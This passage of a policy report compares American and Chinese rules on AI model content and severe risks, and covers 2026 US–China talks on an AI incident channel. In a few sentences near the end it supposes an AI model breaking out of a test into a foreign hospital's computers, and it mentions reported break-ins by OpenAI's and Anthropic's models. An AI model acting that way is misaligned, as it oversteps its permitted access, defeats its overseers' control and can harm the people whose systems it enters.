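The two systems are most alike in testing, since a Chinese developer writes most of its own test questions and an American vendor supplies most of the evidence about its own model. But the Chinese test is much more demanding. Developers ask a model thousands of questions on subjects from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), while M-26-04 doesn't require an agency to ask a model any political questions before buying it.

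The two approaches differ most on disclosure. An American vendor can often keep a slanted instruction if users can see it. Disclosure would not protect a Chinese company whose chatbot supported multiparty elections, and would give the regulator evidence of a violation.

### One model in three settings

Suppose a company trains a model that, when someone asks whether Taiwan should declare independence, answers yes and gives only the arguments in favour.

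If the company sells the model to a US agency, the agency probably wouldn't learn of this answer from the minimum documents. If it found the answer through its own tests, the consequences would depend partly on the cause. The order's ban on "intentionally" encoded judgments doesn't cover a lean that the model picked up from its training data, although the Energy Department's stricter clause would. A deliberate lean breaches the ban unless the user asked for it or can readily see it. In either case, officials could suspend the model under the General Services Administration's clause, but they would more likely ask for a correction. Adding a line to the system prompt telling the model to set out several views might be enough.

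The answer also conflicts with American policy. Trump told Xi Jinping at their November meeting that the United States does not support Taiwan independence, according to the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (Yang and Wang, 2026). The conflict does not itself breach Executive Order 14319, which calls for truth and neutrality, not agreement with the president.

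If the company offers the model to the American public, no federal rule forbids the answer. If the company had secretly trained the model to favour Taiwanese independence, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could investigate under its proposed statement. The FTC would have to prove that the company misled its customers, which would be difficult. Its theory is that users expect the most accurate answer to a factual question, and whether Taiwan should declare independence is mainly a question of values.

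The answer is banned if the company offers the model to the Chinese public. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* explains that Chinese law prohibits content that endangers national security, and that officials read this to include discussion of Taiwan's sovereignty. One such answer would not make the model fail the assessment, since the pass mark is 90%. But once the service was running, the company would have to stop the answer, correct the model and report the case. It would not have to do this for a model that was just as one-sided against independence.

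The results are very different if the question is whether abortion should be legal. The American neutrality principle forbids a hidden instruction to answer yes, whereas none of the 31 risks in the Chinese standard obviously covers it. The Chinese rules protect the Party's position on the subjects it cares about, but they don't require neutrality in general and leave many other political disputes unregulated.

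An American model might do well on much of a test based on China's content rules. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) tested five Chinese and five American models against those rules. Both groups averaged about 89% compliance, and Claude 4.5 scored highest, at 98.3%. The clearest differences were on compliance with China's constitution and on core socialist values. A model with a good average can therefore still fail on the questions that matter most to the regulator.

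### The argument that the difference is one of degree

Within days of the neutrality order, Jim Secreto, a Commerce Department official under Biden, told the Associated Press that Trump's order resembled China's approach in using state power against "disfavored viewpoints". He accepted that the American method was softer but called it "still coercive", because the government was using contracts as leverage. His comments appeared in the AP report carried by the Indian magazine The Week. The Star's version of the report described the order as the first explicit American attempt to shape AI's ideological behaviour.

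Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* goes further, likening the policy to "top-down censorship" and comparing it with China, where AI output must match the Party's ideology. An opinion article, DC Journal's *Trump adopts China's digital authoritarianism*, also goes further, calling the order "state-managed truth" and saying that Republicans who worry about communist values in Chinese models should look as hard at their own government's influence on training.

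The strongest argument that the two approaches are alike is that Washington now treats the values in a model as a matter for government, even if the two governments don't behave identically. Trump named an ideology he wanted kept out of federal models, and changes developers make for agencies can reach the public. The FTC's theory of hidden slant would apply well beyond federal suppliers. In the Anthropic case, a federal appeals court accepted that the principles a developer trains into its model can help justify excluding it as a security risk.

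American officials also talk about spreading national values through AI. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration planned to put "U.S. values" into AI guardrails and roll them out to the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, groups the United States with China and Russia as powers that embed their own values in AI. But Bessent was talking about protections for the most powerful models, so his remark is weak evidence of a plan to control political answers.

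### The argument that it is a difference in kind

Defenders reply that a customer's specification is not censorship. Neil Chilson, a former FTC technologist, noted that the order doesn't even ban an ideological agenda. No subject is off limits to a federal chatbot, and the order prescribes no filters. A company loses a contract if it refuses the American terms, but China bars companies that refuse its terms from offering their chatbots to the Chinese public at all.

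There is also a case for some outside check on developers. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), a study of the values that models express, contrasts the Chinese government's demand for socialist values with the American arrangement, in which the executives of a few companies decide what counts as harmful or helpful for hundreds of millions of users. Nobody elected those executives, and users can't see most of their choices. The order's advocates see it as an overdue check on the technology industry, according to the podcast of the legal affairs site Lawfare.

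Some conservatives present the rejection of "woke AI" as the opposite of the Chinese approach. In March 2025, before Trump signed the order, the Heritage Foundation's *“Green Computing” and Woke AI Is a Gift to China* argued that censorship may slow China's AI development. On this view, Western companies would lose an advantage if they censored their own models to suit political sensibilities. The article specifically warned against doing so at the request of Western governments. That warning would also apply if a Republican official pressed a company to change its chatbot's politics.

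The models' behaviour supports the defenders so far. GPT-5.5 still leaned left in the Washington Post's disputed test almost a year after the order, while Chinese models often refuse lawful political requests set in China. The comparison is imperfect because China's rules have had longer to take effect and many American contracts predate the new terms. But critics who expected the order to make companies censor themselves would have predicted a clearer change in public models by now.

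### Where the two arguments part

The answer depends largely on whether the US government's buying power gives it control over AI companies. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, but the company put the possible cost of the 2026 sanctions in the billions, presumably in large part because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also threatened its other customers. An agency that only stops buying has limited leverage over a company with large sales to the public, but a government has far more if it also makes other customers choose between it and the company.

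The neutrality rules use only the first kind of pressure. Judge Rita Lin found the wider boycott unlawful. But a small company that depends on federal contracts can't easily give them up, so a purchasing rule may work much like a regulation for it.

Probably the most important difference between the two sets of rules is whether the state decides what is true. In China it does on some subjects, such as the events of June 1989. Under the American order, an accurate answer that embarrasses the president satisfies the truth-seeking principle, and the vendor can defend it with evidence.

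The vendor's defence is weaker on disputed ideas such as systemic racism, which Trump's order lists under DEI. Officials could disagree about whether a model that fairly reported research supporting the idea was being truthful or ideological. The US government has no list of correct answers, but its officials would still have to judge such cases.

Courts are the third point of disagreement. Within a month of Trump's announcement, Lin suspended the sanctions challenged in her court. A Chinese company can sue over a particular penalty, but Chinese courts answer to the Party and don't enforce the constitution's free speech clause against the government. American courts protect companies less than Lin's ruling alone suggests, since the appeals court in Washington let a second designation stand. They also help only a company willing to sue its customer, and there may be nothing to challenge if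 an official applies pressure in a private phone call.

The American and Chinese rules, as written, differ in kind. The critics' argument is stronger as a warning about what officials can do outside those rules, through threats, investigations and unexplained decisions. The treatment of Anthropic makes that warning hard to dismiss, even though the terms the company refused concerned weapons and surveillance.

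### Other comparisons

State rules don't fully determine a model's values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* compared models from both countries using a moral foundations questionnaire and the World Values Survey, and found that, in the words of its subtitle, "U.S. Values Persist in Chinese LLMs". China's rules seem to change answers on particular subjects more than a model's general outlook. The same may be true of an American purchasing rule, which would limit both the harm its critics fear and the benefit its supporters expect.

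Wu (2025), in *Techno-Federalism*, argues for a different sort of convergence, in which both countries are moving partly towards fragmented regulation. American states have led on AI law while the federal government has played a limited role, and Chinese local governments have been important in carrying out and experimenting with central policy. This similarity concerns who regulates, so it doesn't support either side of the argument about content. Trump is trying to reverse the American part of this trend through his campaign against state AI laws.

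Chinese state media have focused on a different American measure, the June 2026 export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide. Days later, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download. The Washington Examiner's *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* reports that state media and commentators linked to the government portrayed Washington as restricting access and Beijing as the champion of openness. They had a point about access, because a foreign business can't lose a model it already runs on its own computers. But a downloadable model can still have political limits built into its weights, so making it downloadable doesn't resolve the complaint about censorship.

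### Severe risks

The two governments' lists of severe risks now look more alike than their content rules do.

| Risk | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Classified capability tests under Executive Order 14409, by agreement with developers | Warnings in the AI Safety Governance Frameworks |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Voluntary testing by the Center; company commitments in the September 2026 accord | Warnings in the 2024 requirements and Framework 2.0, which also covers nuclear weapons |
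| Loss of control | The accord and guidance on reporting incidents | Warnings in Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 |
| Discrimination by models | No longer among the Center's tasks; older civil rights law applies | One of the subjects of the assessment before launch |
| Labels on AI-generated content | No longer among the Center's tasks | Compulsory since September 2025 |

The American and Chinese approaches overlap in the first three rows of the table, where most measures in both countries are voluntary or advisory. The American government does more testing of dangerous capabilities than the Chinese government does.

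The American shift created some common ground with China, but the last two rows show that it also removed some. In 2024 both governments treated discrimination by AI as a risk worth testing for. China now requires developers to test public chatbots for it, including by sex, age and ethnicity, while the American testing body has dropped the subject. Some of the Chinese testing, however, covers what a chatbot says about groups rather than whether an employer or bank treats them fairly.

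### What the two governments said in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. By the first meeting, officials were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. Bessent said he doubted those talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI, according to The Daily Signal. He was presenting the talks as possible because the United States was ahead.

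According to the Chinese account, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump in Washington that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its "misuse and abuse". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi urging safeguards and Trump resisting curbs. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

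The channel resembles a Cold War hotline. If an American model broke out of a test and entered a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for a US government attack, and a prompt warning could prevent retaliation. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each government would have to tell the other. This matters because a developer may not know at first how far its model has gone, as the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models showed.

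In a speech at a dinner in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, to keep human judgment in command and to set up the direct channel, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called at the same dinner for cooperation to be the main theme of the relationship.

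At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump named "super intelligence", farm goods and energy as areas for cooperation, according to Yang and Wang. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he also warned that regulation could hamper innovation. The two leaders agreed more about the danger than about how governments should regulate companies.

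The next day Bessent described a firmer commitment, telling CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions using AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in 2024, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account by Yang and Wang mentions human control of AI in general but no military agreement, so it is unclear how far Beijing considers itself committed.

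Bessent also said that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

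### Is a common definition of AI safety still impossible?

The older argument was that democracies could not share a definition of AI safety with a government that treats political criticism as a danger. An article in Lawfare makes a version of this argument, warning that Beijing promotes AI governance in the name of "safety" while building a system of "anticipatory censorship" at home. If a treaty required its members to prevent AI safety risks without listing them, Chinese officials could count an essay about Taiwan as a risk and ask other governments to help suppress it.

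That argument was always stronger against a vague definition than against any agreement. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn*, a commentary from before the American shift, separated the Party's political demands from prudent rules that other countries could learn from. An article on the defence site War on the Rocks likewise finds that the United States shares some of China's aims, such as preventing malicious use of AI.

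The American shift makes it easier for the two countries to write a shared list of AI dangers. Under Biden, US officials wanted "safety" to include discrimination and other social harms, so any common definition raised the question of which ones counted. Trump's officials have narrowed the federal agenda to dangers that Chinese officials also recognise. The two governments can discuss AI models that hack hospitals, for example, without agreeing on whether chatbots may criticise the Chinese Communist Party.

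The shift also makes it harder for American officials to object that Beijing mixes politics with AI policy. The Lowy Institute notes that authoritarian governments argue their societies shouldn't have to accept Western values built into AI. Talk of rolling out "U.S. values" helps them make that case. The two content systems are still not equivalent, but American negotiators now have to explain how a purchasing rule differs from a censorship rule, which they did not have to do in 2024.

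The focus on security also makes cooperation harder, because security officials worry first about harm to their own country, often from the other country in the talks, while safety researchers can worry about harm to anyone. American cyber tests are classified, and part of the Center's job is to find weaknesses in Chinese models. Sharing a test for hacking ability could reveal what American agencies know how to do. Loss of control is probably the easiest subject for cooperation, because neither government gains when its own companies' models escape. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports analysts' view that AI is a shared risk but that competition still looms over the talks.

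The two governments do not fully share even a vocabulary. According to Berkowitz, the White House announced in September that both would call the technology "super intelligence". In the Chinese account of the November meeting, Trump uses that term, but Xi still uses the ordinary Chinese word for artificial intelligence. Xi also speaks of *anquan* risks, which in Party usage can include threats to the Party's rule. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

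The incident channel can work without a shared definition of safety if officials agree on a list of events to report. A model entering another country's computer systems without being instructed to would be an obvious first entry. Xi's September phrase, "misuse and abuse", is too broad for this list because a Chinese official could apply it to an American chatbot's account of Tiananmen.
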